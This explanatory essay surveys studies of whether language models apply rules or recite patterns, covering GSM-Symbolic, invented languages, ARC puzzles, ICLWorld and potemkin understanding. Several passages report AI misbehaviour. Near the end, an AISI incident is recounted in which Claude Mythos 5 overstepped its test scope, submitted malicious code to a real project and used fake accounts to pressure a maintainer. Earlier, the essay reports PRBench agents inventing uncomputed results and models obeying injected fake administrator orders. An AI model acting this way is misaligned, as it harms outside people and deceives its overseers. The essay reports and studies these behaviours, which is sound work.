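Here p is the probability of a right answer, and V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version. The term u varies by template because some questions are harder than others, regardless of their names and numbers. If a model does worse on the new versions, b is negative. They estimated b 2,000 times, each time on a random selection of templates, to see how much the estimate varied. For only 8 of the 20 models, b differed significantly from zero.

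A drop in scores that isn't statistically significant may still be real, and a test with only 100 original questions will miss small drops. Nearly all the models that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested moved in the same direction, which also suggests a real effect. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because every model answered the same questions, and all the scores would fall together if the new versions happened to be harder.

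The new versions seem to have been slightly harder. Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the numbers close to the original range, but Długosz and colleagues found that they tended to be larger. They measured the load of a question by adding the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. A question containing 44, 58 and 5 has a load of 1.64 + 1.76 + 0.70, or 4.1, and adding a zero to the end of each number raises it to 7.1. Once they allowed for this load, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. When a model could write a short program and leave the calculation to a computer, the size of the numbers no longer had a significant effect.

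The eight models also seemed to fail for different reasons. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote programs, which suggests that its arithmetic was weak. Gemma-2b's disappeared when the worked examples in the prompt began by listing the given quantities, so it may have lost track of which number went with which quantity. There were only two models for which Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except patterns learned in training.

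This undermines the general conclusion that Mirzadeh and colleagues drew, but it provides little evidence about today's leading systems, because Długosz and colleagues left out proprietary models and tested nothing with more than 30 billion weights. The original study had the same weakness. *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, another statistical critique, points out that all but one of the open models in the original study had 9 billion weights or fewer.

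### Sentences that should make no difference

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made the problems longer by adding clauses, and accuracy fell with each one. In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $6 + $25, or $31. An added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which brings the total to $6 + $7.50 + $10.50, or $24. A second added clause takes 25% off any bill over $10, which lowers the total to $18.

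A drop in accuracy on longer problems is roughly what one would expect from any solver who occasionally slips. Someone who gets each step right 98% of the time will finish four steps correctly 92% of the time and eight steps 85%. However, Mirzadeh and colleagues report that the drop became steeper as they added clauses, which a constant error rate per step would not produce.

The most quoted result in GSM-Symbolic comes from adding an irrelevant detail to math word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy fell in every model tested, by more than 65% in the worst case, and GPT-4o went from 94.9% to 63.0%. Showing a model eight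 solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant detail usually didn't help.

An obvious objection is that the wording is ambiguous. People normally mention things because they matter, so a reader might suppose that the small kiwis don't count. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes a March 2026 test of this idea using Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released the questions with irrelevant sentences, so the experimenters had Claude Opus 4.6 write new ones. This gave 945 usable questions, but when the experimenters had GPT-5.5 check the added sentences, it classified only 117 as truly irrelevant.

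One accepted question mentions a discount on orders of 50 or more anchors, but the order in the question is smaller. One rejected question says that three of a basketball player's baskets turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which could well change the answer. Scores fell about as much as in the original study on the full set, but only by 0 to 2 points on the 117 accepted questions, a drop statistically indistinguishable from zero. The GPT-4o version tested already existed in 2024, so newer models can't fully explain the smaller drop.

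This is good evidence that many supposedly irrelevant sentences are not clearly irrelevant, but weaker evidence that models reliably ignore the ones that are. With only 117 questions, a real drop of three or four points could easily go unnoticed. The questions were also chosen by a language model, GPT-5.5, which may have favoured sentences that language models easily ignore. When Claude Opus did the sorting instead, it kept 36% of the questions and its choices often differed from GPT-5.5's, but the drop was still indistinguishable from zero. Human judges would have provided a better test than either model.

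*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) creates 4,473 altered versions of 100 school problems. Most of the alterations, such as paraphrases, misspellings, odd formatting and irrelevant sentences, leave the answer unchanged. These come in increasing strengths, and a model's collapse point is the first strength at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the unaltered problems. For example, a model that scores 95% on the unaltered problems collapses when its accuracy drops below 76%.

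The strongest of the four models, OpenAI's o4-mini, dates from 2025. The stronger models handled new wording, misspellings and formatting well. Irrelevant material caused GPT-4o-mini to fail, but not Gemini 2.5 Flash. The performance of all four fell sharply when Golsefid added instructions that conflicted with the task, ranging from a mild suggestion to a fake order from an administrator. This result is hard to interpret as evidence about arithmetic, because a model that follows an instruction to answer wrongly may still be able to work out the right answer.

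All four models also did badly on problems with an impossible premise. A made-up example is a child who takes 45 sweets from a jar of 30. They tended to calculate an answer instead of objecting, though they reliably objected when a problem left out essential information. A system that applied the usual procedure without checking whether the situation made sense would behave this way. But many schoolchildren do the same. In a French study from around 1980, most of the younger pupils calculated the age of a ship's captain from the number of sheep and goats on board.

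### Familiar tasks under other rules

A system that has memorised a procedure can still solve a problem when the names and numbers change, so researchers also change the procedure the problem requires. Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues did this for eleven familiar tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). Models had to add in bases other than ten, predict what Python programs would do if lists were numbered from 1 instead of 0, and judge chess openings in which the knights and bishops had swapped starting squares.

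*On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) uses similar sums, such as 14 + 57 in base 8. The answer is 73, but a solver who reverts to base 10 will write 71.

In the study by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4 and the other models usually did better than guessing under the changed rules, but consistently and substantially worse than under the ordinary ones. To check whether the models had simply misread the instructions, the researchers added easy questions about the new conditions, such as "which number comes after 18 in base 9?" (20). GPT-4 mostly passed these checks, so misreading does not account for the drop.

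The models also did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so training text contains far more examples of them. Someone who understands place value should find all four about equally easy, apart from the extra digits needed above base ten. This comparison is more informative than the overall drop because all four bases are unfamiliar to most people, and the only large difference between them is how much of each a model is likely to have read.

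The drop alone is not decisive, because people are also slower and less accurate in base 9. But most adults who learned the rule would still get the sums right if they took their time, and the models could likewise write out intermediate steps. These models predate current reasoning models, which are trained to produce long chains of steps. Results from 2026 suggest that such training matters a great deal when symbols or rules are unfamiliar.

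### Letter strings and invented alphabets

Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 did as well as or better than university students on several kinds of analogy puzzle. One kind asks how i j k l should change if a b c d changes to a b c e. Most people answer i j k m. Webb and his colleagues concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in language models without specific training on such puzzles.

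Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that the models relied on their familiarity with the alphabet. They gave people and models the same sort of puzzle with invented alphabets, made by swapping some letters or replacing all of them with symbols. The prompt showed the new alphabet in full. For example, when e and m swap places, the alphabet begins a b c d m f g and later runs j k l e n. If a b c d becomes a b c m, then i j k l should become i j k e. People still scored high with the invented alphabets, but the scores of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply.

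Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that finding the next letter in an unfamiliar alphabet depends on working out positions in a list, and that language models were known to be bad at counting. When they let GPT-4 write and run code that could do the counting, it performed about as well as people. They interpreted this as evidence that GPT-4 could already reason by analogy but lacked the counting skill the problems also required.

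Lewis and Mitchell had partly answered this by confirming that the models could usually name the next or previous letter in an invented alphabet. But a full puzzle takes several such steps, and small errors add up. GPT-4's success with code is hard to explain unless it had found the right relation, since code can look up positions but doesn't choose which ones. People probably use an aid too, since they have the new alphabet in front of them and many can follow it with a finger. It seems fair to credit GPT-4 with the analogy and still say that its grasp of "next" depended heavily on the ordinary alphabet.

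### Invented languages

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, used unfamiliar symbols much more extensively. Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021. In its strong form, the idea is that everything a model writes can be explained by which symbols tend to occur near which others. Zimmerman and colleagues described invented languages to several models without giving any examples of the output, and designed the languages so that following the patterns of ordinary text would lead to the wrong answer.

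One experiment used pairs of letters that hardly ever occur together in English. GPT-4o wrote stories under three different instructions:

1. When the prompt simply asked for an ordinary story, the rare pairs typically made up 0% of the letter pairs in the text.
2. When the prompt also contained a list of the rare pairs but still asked for ordinary English, the figure was 0.2%.
3. When the prompt presented the same list as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it, the figure was 57%.

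Both of the last two prompts contained the list, so GPT-4o was not just echoing symbols from the prompt. In another experiment, the models had to pair each main verb with an extra, irrelevant verb that ended in -qw. When they were also told that the extra verb should be unrelated in meaning to the main one, all the models chose less similar verbs.

In the hardest experiment, models had to translate between two invented languages while following about 15 rules at once. In the first language, the endings -qw, -jx and -kz mark past, present and future. In the second, -jx marks the past, -kz the present and -qw the future. A model that copied the endings would turn every past event into a future one. When Qwen3, an open-weight model from Alibaba, could reason before answering, its translation sometimes matched the answer key exactly.

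Another version replaced letters with numerals and punctuation marks, so that the right answer shared no characters with the prompt. Qwen3 with reasoning had a median score of 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match with the answer key. GPT-4o was next at 0.06, Qwen3 without reasoning scored no higher than that, and two other models scored 0.

The exact matches are the strongest evidence, because an exact match under 15 rules is very unlikely to happen by luck, and a search of eight large collections of training text found almost none of the material. Zimmerman and colleagues also report that the models' translations were closer to the answer key than random strings were, but random strings are easy to beat. A few exact matches are enough to refute the claim that models can only reproduce familiar sequences, which is all that Zimmerman and colleagues set out to do. They explicitly do not claim that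 the models understand as people do.

The sharp drop in scores between the two translation tasks fits the earlier findings about number bases and alphabets. Unfamiliar symbols make a rule harder for these models to apply, even when the instructions include the rule in plain English. We can't treat this difficulty as a fixed limit on what Qwen3 grasps, because its scores differ with and without reasoning even though the weights are the same.

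### One rule and ten grids

ConceptARC is a set of coloured-grid puzzles organised by concept. Models have to infer each puzzle's rule from a few demonstrations, whereas in the experiments with number bases and invented languages they received the rule in words. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* reported the first results in 2023. With three guesses allowed on each grid, people's accuracy ranged from 83% to 97% across the 16 concepts, and GPT-4's ranged from 3% to 33%.

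Mondorf and colleagues published ConceptARC-100, the larger set with ten test grids per puzzle, in November 2026. The best model on it, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid on 93% of the puzzles but all ten on only 23%. It solved 63% of the grids on average. If it had an independent 63% chance of solving each grid, it would solve all ten on about 1% of the puzzles. Its successes are therefore concentrated in certain puzzles, which suggests that it has a dependable rule for some and a partial or accidental one for many others.

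Flawed puzzles probably don't explain much of this. Mondorf and colleagues reviewed all 1,600 puzzles by hand, and in 69% of them, each of the ten grids could be solved by at least one model. Qwen3.5-27B did well on spatial ideas, scoring 83% on puzzles about the centre of something, but badly on comparing and counting, scoring 36% on "same or different" and 33% on "count". The counting puzzles may be unusually awkward because they show the count as coloured stripes on top of the original grid. The language models averaged 54% on the older ConceptARC, compared with 31% on these puzzles, but ConceptARC has been public since 2023 and may have been in their training data.

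Three demonstrations may be too few for some systems. Mondorf and colleagues trained a very small network from scratch on the demonstrations alone. With three per puzzle, it completed all ten test grids on 2% of the puzzles. With 24, it did so on 58%, well ahead of every language model in the study. This comparison favours the small network, which had eight times as many demonstrations and was trained only on these puzzles. Still, it shows that whether a system appears to have found a rule can depend heavily on how many examples it was given.

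Mondorf and colleagues also recorded Qwen3.5-27B's activations just after it had read the demonstrations, and checked whether similar puzzles produced similar activations. In the early layers, puzzles with the same arrangement of objects tended to have similar activations. In later layers, similarity depended most on the operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving an object. At the layer where this effect was strongest, two puzzles with the same operation had more similar activations than two with different operations 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For two puzzles about the same concept, such as "inside and outside", the figure was 65%.

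When Mondorf and colleagues compared only puzzles that looked alike, the clustering by operation barely weakened, so appearance doesn't explain it. Qwen3.5-27B seems to register what kind of change a puzzle involves, even when puzzles differ in most other ways. But the researchers did not alter these internal states to see whether the answers changed. Without an experiment like the one on Othello-GPT's stored board, we can't tell whether the model uses this information when it fills in a grid.

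### Three rules for the same task

In *ICLWorld* (November 2026), Liu, Li and colleagues tested some of the strongest current models on rules they could not have known in advance. In 110 of the 160 tasks, the model operates a computer, and in the other 50 it controls a simulated two-armed robot at a table. Liu and colleagues built all the software and recorded all the demonstrations themselves, so that no model could have seen them in training.

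Each task comes with three alternative rules that share the same goal and starting position. In one task, the model must open a safe cell on a Minesweeper board. The first rule requires the cell whose neighbouring clues have the smallest sum, the second the cell with the most unopened neighbours, and the third the cell closest to the upper-left corner. A model that always does what seems natural can satisfy at most one of the three. Without any rule, the three models that Liu and colleagues checked succeeded on at most 8% of computer tasks and on no robot tasks. Most of those successes were lucky guesses, such as opening the first safe cell in reading order.

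The model learns the rule from either a written description or a video of a person applying it. It then acts in one of three settings, although not every task allows all three. In a replay, it faces the same situation as in the video. In a resampled task, the rule and software stay the same but details change, such as the list of songs to rename. In a relocated task, the model applies the same rule in a different application with its own layout, or with a different robot arm and table.

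Over the whole set, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 82% of computer runs and GPT-6 Astra in 76%. On robot tasks, their success rates were 27% and 26%. None of the other four models (Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi K3) exceeded 36% on computer tasks or 12% on robot tasks.

Thirteen of the computer tasks allow a direct comparison between a replay and a new instance. The table gives the average success rates.

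| Models and form of the rule | Replay | New instance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, video | 100.0% | 88.5% |
| Other four models, video | 84.6% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, text | 80.8% | 84.6% |
| Other four models, text | 57.7% | 53.8% |

In a replay, a model can succeed by repeating the actions in the video, much as LOOK-UP returns a stored distance. The weaker models seem to have done this often, since their success nearly halved once copying no longer worked. When they were given a written rule, which contains no actions to copy, their scores hardly changed. Anyone testing them only on replays would have thought they learned better from videos than from descriptions. The two strongest models lost much less. Claude's loss amounts to one task out of 13 and GPT-6 Astra's to two, with each task worth almost 8 points of a model's score.

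On computers, switching to a different application did not lower scores further. On 37 tasks, the two strongest models stayed within three points of their average on new instances in the original software. The other four improved by about 12 points, perhaps because some of the replacement applications were easier to navigate. A change that looks large to a person may not be large for a model. A new list of songs hurt the weaker models more than a redesigned music library did, even though it looks like a smaller change, because it removed their shortcut.

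Liu and colleagues also tested whether GPT-6 Astra could follow all three rules for the same task after watching the videos. On the 37 computer tasks in this part of the study, it succeeded on 18 under the first rule, 18 under the second and 28 under the third. It succeeded under all three on 14, or 38%. Testing only the third rule would have given a success rate of 76%.

The model could have completed at most 49% of tasks under all three rules, since that was its lowest score under any one of them, so the 38% is better than it looks. If its successes under each rule had been independent, it would have completed only about 18% of tasks under all three. When it could do a task under one rule, then, it could often do it under the others too. Scores probably differed between rules partly because of habit. In a task about labelling the difficulty of programming problems, models followed rules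 based on the number of examples on the screen more often than one based on whether the problem's ID was odd or even. Both kinds of rule are equally easy to state, but nothing on the screen suggests the odd-or-even rule.

Before each run, Liu and colleagues asked the model a multiple-choice question about the rule, using a separate copy of the conversation so that the answer could not influence the run. GPT-6 Astra chose the right answer for 97% of computer tasks and 98% of robot tasks, but it succeeded in 58% of the computer runs and 20% of the robot runs.

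The robot result reflects dexterity more than understanding of the rules. In one run, GPT-6 Astra had to load four coloured blocks into a box in a particular order. It picked the correct block first, but the block didn't settle into place. After several attempts to grasp it again, the model gave up and reported that it could not correct the position. This failure doesn't show that the model misunderstood the order. It gave up in 76% of its failed robot runs, which suggests that it usually recognised when it had failed.

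The gap on computers is harder to attribute to poor dexterity, since clicking and typing require little. Choosing the right rule from a list is easier than working it out unaided, so the 97% may overstate what the model had learned. Many of the tasks are also long, and the rule governs only one part of them. In the main experiment, GPT-6 Astra earned partial credit in 27% of its failed computer runs, meaning it had applied the rule correctly to at least some of the items or at the step where it mattered. In the other 73%, the checking program could not confirm any correct application of the rule in the final state.

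## Models that state a rule correctly but fail to apply it

In ICLWorld, GPT-6 Astra identified the right rule far more often than it followed that rule, but the tasks were long and some required steady control of a robot arm. Models have shown the same gap in tasks as short as writing a few rhyming lines. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) call such failures potemkins in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, after the sham villages Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. They also explain why the gap matters when models take exams written for people.

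### Why a short exam works for people

A person who understands haiku can define one, write one on any subject and tell haiku from other poems. An examiner can't check all of this, so she asks a few questions and infers the rest. Mancoridis and colleagues think this inference works because people misunderstand things in a small number of consistent ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every example wrong in the same way, so an examiner can find the mistake with a single question.

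They express this formally:

1. Take all the strings of text that bear on a concept, such as poems that may or may not be haikus.
2. An interpretation f gives each string x the value 1 if it counts as valid and 0 if it doesn't. Only one interpretation, f*, is correct.
3. Let H be the set of interpretations that people might hold. It contains f* and a limited number of misunderstandings.
4. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings that rules out every misunderstanding in H. If f belongs to H and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

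In the made-up case below, people misunderstand haikus in only two ways. Each column gives the answers to "Is this a haiku?" for one poem.

| Who answers | 5-7-5 poem | 5-8-5 poem | 4-4-4 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who understands haikus | Yes | No | No |
| Someone who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 | No | Yes | No |
| Someone who thinks any three-line poem will do | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A machine | Yes | No | Yes |

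The 5-8-5 poem forms a keystone set by itself because both mistaken people accept it. The machine correctly rejects it, so an examiner who knew only how people go wrong would conclude that the machine understands haikus. But the machine wrongly accepts the 4-4-4 poem. Formally, a model has potemkin understanding when it gets everything in a keystone set right but its interpretation differs from the correct one, f*. Each string it gets wrong is a potemkin.

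Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystones are a valid test for machines if machines can hold exactly the interpretations in H. A weaker condition would be enough, that no machine holds a mistaken interpretation that produces correct answers on S. Even this weaker condition needs some argument, because a model's training is so unlike a person's schooling. Without the condition, passing the exam still supports a narrower prediction. A model that gets 95% of a random sample of exam questions right should get about 95% on another sample from the same exam. The condition is needed to infer from the exam that the model can use the concept in other ways.

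### The rhyme that didn't rhyme

Mancoridis and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It explained the scheme clearly and correctly. They then asked it to write in that scheme, and it produced words that did not rhyme. When asked about the result, it seemed to recognise the fault.

Here the explanation is the keystone and the failed verse is the potemkin. The last answer makes the combination strange, because a person who had the wrong idea of ABAB would presumably have defended the verse, and a person who could not hear rhymes would not have noticed the problem.

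The last answer also makes the example an awkward fit for the formal definition. An interpretation assigns each string one value, but GPT-4o treated the verse as valid when writing it and later correctly judged it invalid. GPT-4o therefore does not seem to have had a single mistaken interpretation. It could apply the standard when judging a verse but did not meet it when writing one.

### Thirty-two concepts

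To find out how often models define a concept correctly but fail to apply it, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. They asked seven models to define each concept and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. They then tested how well each model could use the concepts it had defined correctly.

In the classification task, the model decided whether an example was a true instance of the concept. Doctoral students in economics wrote the game theory examples. Psychologists labelled the examples of biases, which were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. In the generation task, the model produced an instance under constraints, such as a slant rhyme (a near rhyme) about friendship that used dialogue and contained the word "gravity". In the editing task, the model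 changed an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one. It might complete a haiku that was missing a part.

The researchers report a "potemkin rate" for each task. For generation and editing, this is the share of wrong answers. For classification, where guessing is right 50% of the time, they doubled this share so that a rate of 1 means chance performance. The table gives both versions.

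| Model | Classification, reported rate | Classification, wrong answers | Generation, wrong answers | Editing, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | about 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | about 27% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | about 24% | 39% | 52% |
| All seven models | 0.55 | about 28% | 40% | 40% |

The averages combine subjects with very different results. Gemini 2.0 failed every generation task in game theory, though it misclassified only about 18% of the game theory examples. One task was to build a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where nobody can gain without someone else losing. A model could fail this task through errors in tracking the numbers rather than a misunderstanding of Pareto optimality. Each model also had at most nine attempts, one per concept.

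With the biases, by contrast, generating examples was easier than classifying them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always generated an acceptable example, but it disagreed with the psychologists' labels about 31% of the time. Each label was the majority view of three psychologists who had read a stranger's post, so some of these disagreements may be reasonable.

### Does a model agree with itself?

A model that misuses a concept might have a consistent but mistaken idea of it, or no settled idea. Mancoridis and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by asking nine models to produce five true and five false instances of each concept. In a separate conversation, they showed each instance to the model that had written it and asked whether it was a true instance. They again doubled the share of mismatches to get an incoherence score.

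The average score was 0.22, meaning that models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, while the other seven scored 0.19 or lower. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored 0.03, or about one contradiction in 67 cases. So the evidence for incoherence comes mostly from two models. The low scores don't show that the other models understood the concepts correctly, since a model can be consistently wrong.

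The researchers also devised a procedure that needs no human judges. They gave a model a question from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. If it answered correctly, they had it write five more questions on the same concept, answer them, and then grade its own answers. They also had it write slightly wrong answers and grade those, in case it marked every answer correct. About 31% of the time, the model's grade didn't match whether it had written the answer to be right or wrong, which the researchers report as a rate of 0.62.

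"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" calls the score from its automatic procedure a lower bound on potemkins, because whenever a model's answer conflicts with its own grade of that answer, one of them must be wrong, and the procedure misses cases where the model approves a wrong answer. But the mistake may not be about the concept, since an arithmetic slip or an ambiguous question would also produce a conflict. The automatic procedure also ranks the models very differently from the incoherence test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had nearly the worst incoherence score but the best score on the automatic procedure, at 0.36, while o3-mini scored 0.03 on incoherence and 0.66 on the automatic procedure. This would be hard to explain if both procedures measured how coherent a model's concepts are.

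### What survives the criticism

Critics of the study point out that people also fail to apply definitions they can recite. Richard Feynman's physics students in Brazil, for example, would have passed a test of definitions they could not apply. If H includes people like them, a definition is not a keystone even for humans, and a model that defines a concept and then misuses it is making a mistake that humans make too. The framework offers no way to establish that a given set of questions is a keystone set, and the researchers assume that a clear definition is enough.

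They partly anticipated this objection. In a further analysis, they required a model to define the concept and classify several examples correctly, then checked whether it could answer ten more questions. The stricter requirement improved later performance only modestly. They also give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. But they never gave the tasks to people, so we can't tell from their results whether the gap is larger in models than in humans.

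A second complaint is that doubling the classification error rate can mislead readers. The doubling is reasonable, because a model that guesses on half of the questions will get only a quarter of them all wrong, and doubling that figure gives the share it guessed on. But a reader who sees a rate of 0.55 will naturally assume that models got 55% of classifications wrong, when they got about 28% wrong. Some critics have also mistakenly halved the generation and editing rates, although the researchers doubled only the classification rate in that part of the study.

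The models are also old. The newest date from early 2025, and systems released since are far stronger. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, a 2026 study, tests somewhat newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The researchers altered correct definitions of technical terms and asked the models to judge them. No model found the fault in 69 of the altered definitions. One of these lacked only the words "between the user and the system", and the researchers accept that people would also find such omissions hard to spot.

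Reasoning sometimes made the results worse. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one of the other models rejected. One was a definition of demand paging, a method of managing computer memory, that left out a necessary element: pages are loaded only when something refers to them. Opus 4.6 stated this element in its reasoning but still marked the incomplete definition as correct. It clearly had the right definition available and read the faulty one generously.

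The argument about exams still holds because it does not depend on any particular model. The study also still shows, at the lower error rates, that several models from 2024 and early 2025 could define concepts much better than they could use them. It does not support the claim that no human would show this pattern, since nobody measured whether humans do, or any claims about the leading models of late 2026.

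### Five uses of one rule

Dictionaries and textbooks contain definitions of every concept in that benchmark, so a model could have learned to state the definitions separately from learning to apply them. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, reduced this problem by using ARC puzzles, whose rules the solver has to infer. For each puzzle they had a generator, a program that makes new pairs of grids, and a verifier, a program that applies the intended rule, so they could check answers automatically.

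They tested five uses of each rule. The last column of the table illustrates each use with the simple rule "output the colour in the middle of the row".

| Use | What the model must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Write a program that carries out the rule | Return the middle cell of any row |
| Classification | Judge whether each of five pairs follows the rule | Reject 2 5 7 → 7 |
| Constrained generation | Make up a new pair that follows it | 3 9 1 → 9 |
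| Editing | Repair a faulty pair without changing too much | Turn 4 6 8 → 8 into 4 6 8 → 6 |
| Inversion | Find an input that would give a certain output | For 5, answer 1 5 3 |

The program had to work on the puzzle's own grids and on about 300 further pairs. In classification, the model had to judge all five pairs correctly. Some of the faulty pairs came from mistakes people had made on the same puzzles, and the models misjudged these more often than most of the artificial ones.

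Beger and colleagues ran five models twice on 400 public puzzles from the original ARC set and on 50 new puzzles they made by hand. They mostly used low reasoning-effort settings. The independence baseline in the table is the score a model would get on all five uses of the public puzzles if success on one use were unrelated to success on another.

| Model | Standard puzzle | All five uses | Independence baseline | Standard, new puzzles | All five, new puzzles |
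|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 40.0% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 30.2% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 34.0% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 8.1% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 20.1% | 17% | 2% |

On the public puzzles, the models scored 63–89% in the standard format and 21–58% on all five uses. Kimi K2.5 came last in the standard format but did about as well as Claude on all five uses, so the standard score is a poor guide even to which models are better at using a rule.

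### How much of the drop is arithmetic

Some of the drop comes simply from having to succeed five times instead of once. For GPT-5.4, the success rates on the five uses were 73.6%, 83.8%, 77.2%, 84.0% and 85.1%, and the baseline is their product:

0.736 × 0.838 × 0.772 × 0.840 × 0.851 ≈ 0.340

GPT-5.4 actually passed all five on 46.6% of occasions, so its successes tended to fall on the same puzzles. This could happen if it had grasped some rules and not others, or if some puzzles were easier in every format. The overlap was still far below the maximum possible, which was 73.6%, its lowest single score.

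Beger and colleagues ran a control to separate inconsistency across uses from ordinary unreliability. They took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five uses and tested each use ten more times. Trying five different uses once each exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% when a single use was tried five times. The difference of about 5 points is statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 10.5).

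Most of the failures in this control therefore look like ordinary unreliability. A model that fails each question at random 5% of the time would fail at least one of five in 23% of trials. When the researchers left out constrained generation, the difference almost vanished, at 15.0% against 14.4%. But they had selected puzzles that GPT-5.4 handled well in every format, and a patchy grasp of rules would show up mostly on the puzzles they excluded.

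The models also did much worse on the new puzzles in the standard format, so unfamiliarity or difficulty accounts for a good part of the fall to 1–8%. Developers have reportedly trained at least one of these models, Claude Opus 4.6, on the public puzzles. The classification scores on the new puzzles are also weak evidence, because answering "invalid" every time would earn 16%, while Gemini scored 19% and MiniMax 14%. People have not attempted all five uses. At least one colleague of each puzzle's author solved it in the standard format, but many people who could do that could not write the program.

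### When the model's own program was right

In the most direct test of this gap, Beger and colleagues used only puzzles for which a model had written a program that worked on all the puzzle's examples. They compared the program's output with the model's answers in the other formats. The output matched 99.1% of the correct answers but only 21.1% of the incorrect ones. The researchers take this as direct evidence that models give answers that contradict rules they have stated correctly.

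Low agreement, such as the 21% here, is almost guaranteed, because a wrong answer can match the program only if the program is also wrong about that case. A perfect program would agree with none of the wrong answers. Still, a slightly mistaken rule, applied faithfully, would explain only about a fifth of the errors. In the rest, running the model's own program would have exposed the mistake.

Models that had stated a rule correctly usually applied it if the rule was familiar, but failed quite often if it was new. The counts that Beger and colleagues publish imply that, after writing a working program on familiar puzzles, the models misjudged 7% of pairs, made up a faulty pair 16% of the time and got 10% of inversions wrong. On new puzzles, the figures were 19%, 40% and 30%, though the last two rest on only 128 attempts each. The programs for the new puzzles were also less reliable, and agreed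 with only 94.0% of the right answers.

Each use took place in a fresh conversation, so the model did not have access to its program when it judged or invented pairs. It had to infer the rule again and may have inferred a different one. The same pattern would be much odder in a person, who would remember the rule after working it out. An experimenter would have to leave the stated rule in the conversation to show that a model fails to apply it, rather than fails to infer it a second time.

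### Missing understanding or faulty execution

A model that states a rule and then breaks it may never have understood the rule. This explanation is most plausible for textbook concepts. A model can define a Shakespearean sonnet because many texts do, whether or not it can write one. The explanation is less plausible when a model writes a working program for a puzzle made after its training, because there was no program to copy. Even then, the ability to write code might be partly separate from the ability to handle particular cases. Reid and Vempala found that GPT models could code an algorithm more reliably than they could work through an example of it.

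Alternatively, the model may understand the rule but make mistakes when applying it. More reasoning should then help, and in PotARCin it did. When Beger and colleagues switched off Claude's extended thinking, its score on all five uses fell from 37.6% to 21.8%. Editing scores fell most, by 22.7 points, and classification scores least, by 9.5. Editing requires producing a whole correct grid, which leaves more room for mistakes than the yes-or-no answer in classification. But Claude also needs thinking to find the rule, and its success at writing the program fell by 18.8 points, so mistakes in applying the rule can't explain the whole drop.

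The same ambiguity arises in scientific work. *PRBench* (2026) describes AI agents that had to reproduce the results of physics papers. The agents often showed a strong grasp of the method and wrote code that looked complete, but their numerical results were wrong. The paper groups conceptual, numerical and architectural mistakes together as failed implementation, although a conceptual mistake suggests missing understanding and a numerical one may not. It also reports that agents made up plausible results they had not computed, which means they had stopped following the procedure rather than made a mistake while following it.

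### Knowing a rule and not acting on it

People often know what they should do and are able to do it, but do something else. A model might likewise lack the disposition to act on what it knows. The clearest evidence comes from a security test that went wrong at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) recounts how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked people unconnected to the test in July 2026. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

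In the test described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 was given the task of retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people or organisations.

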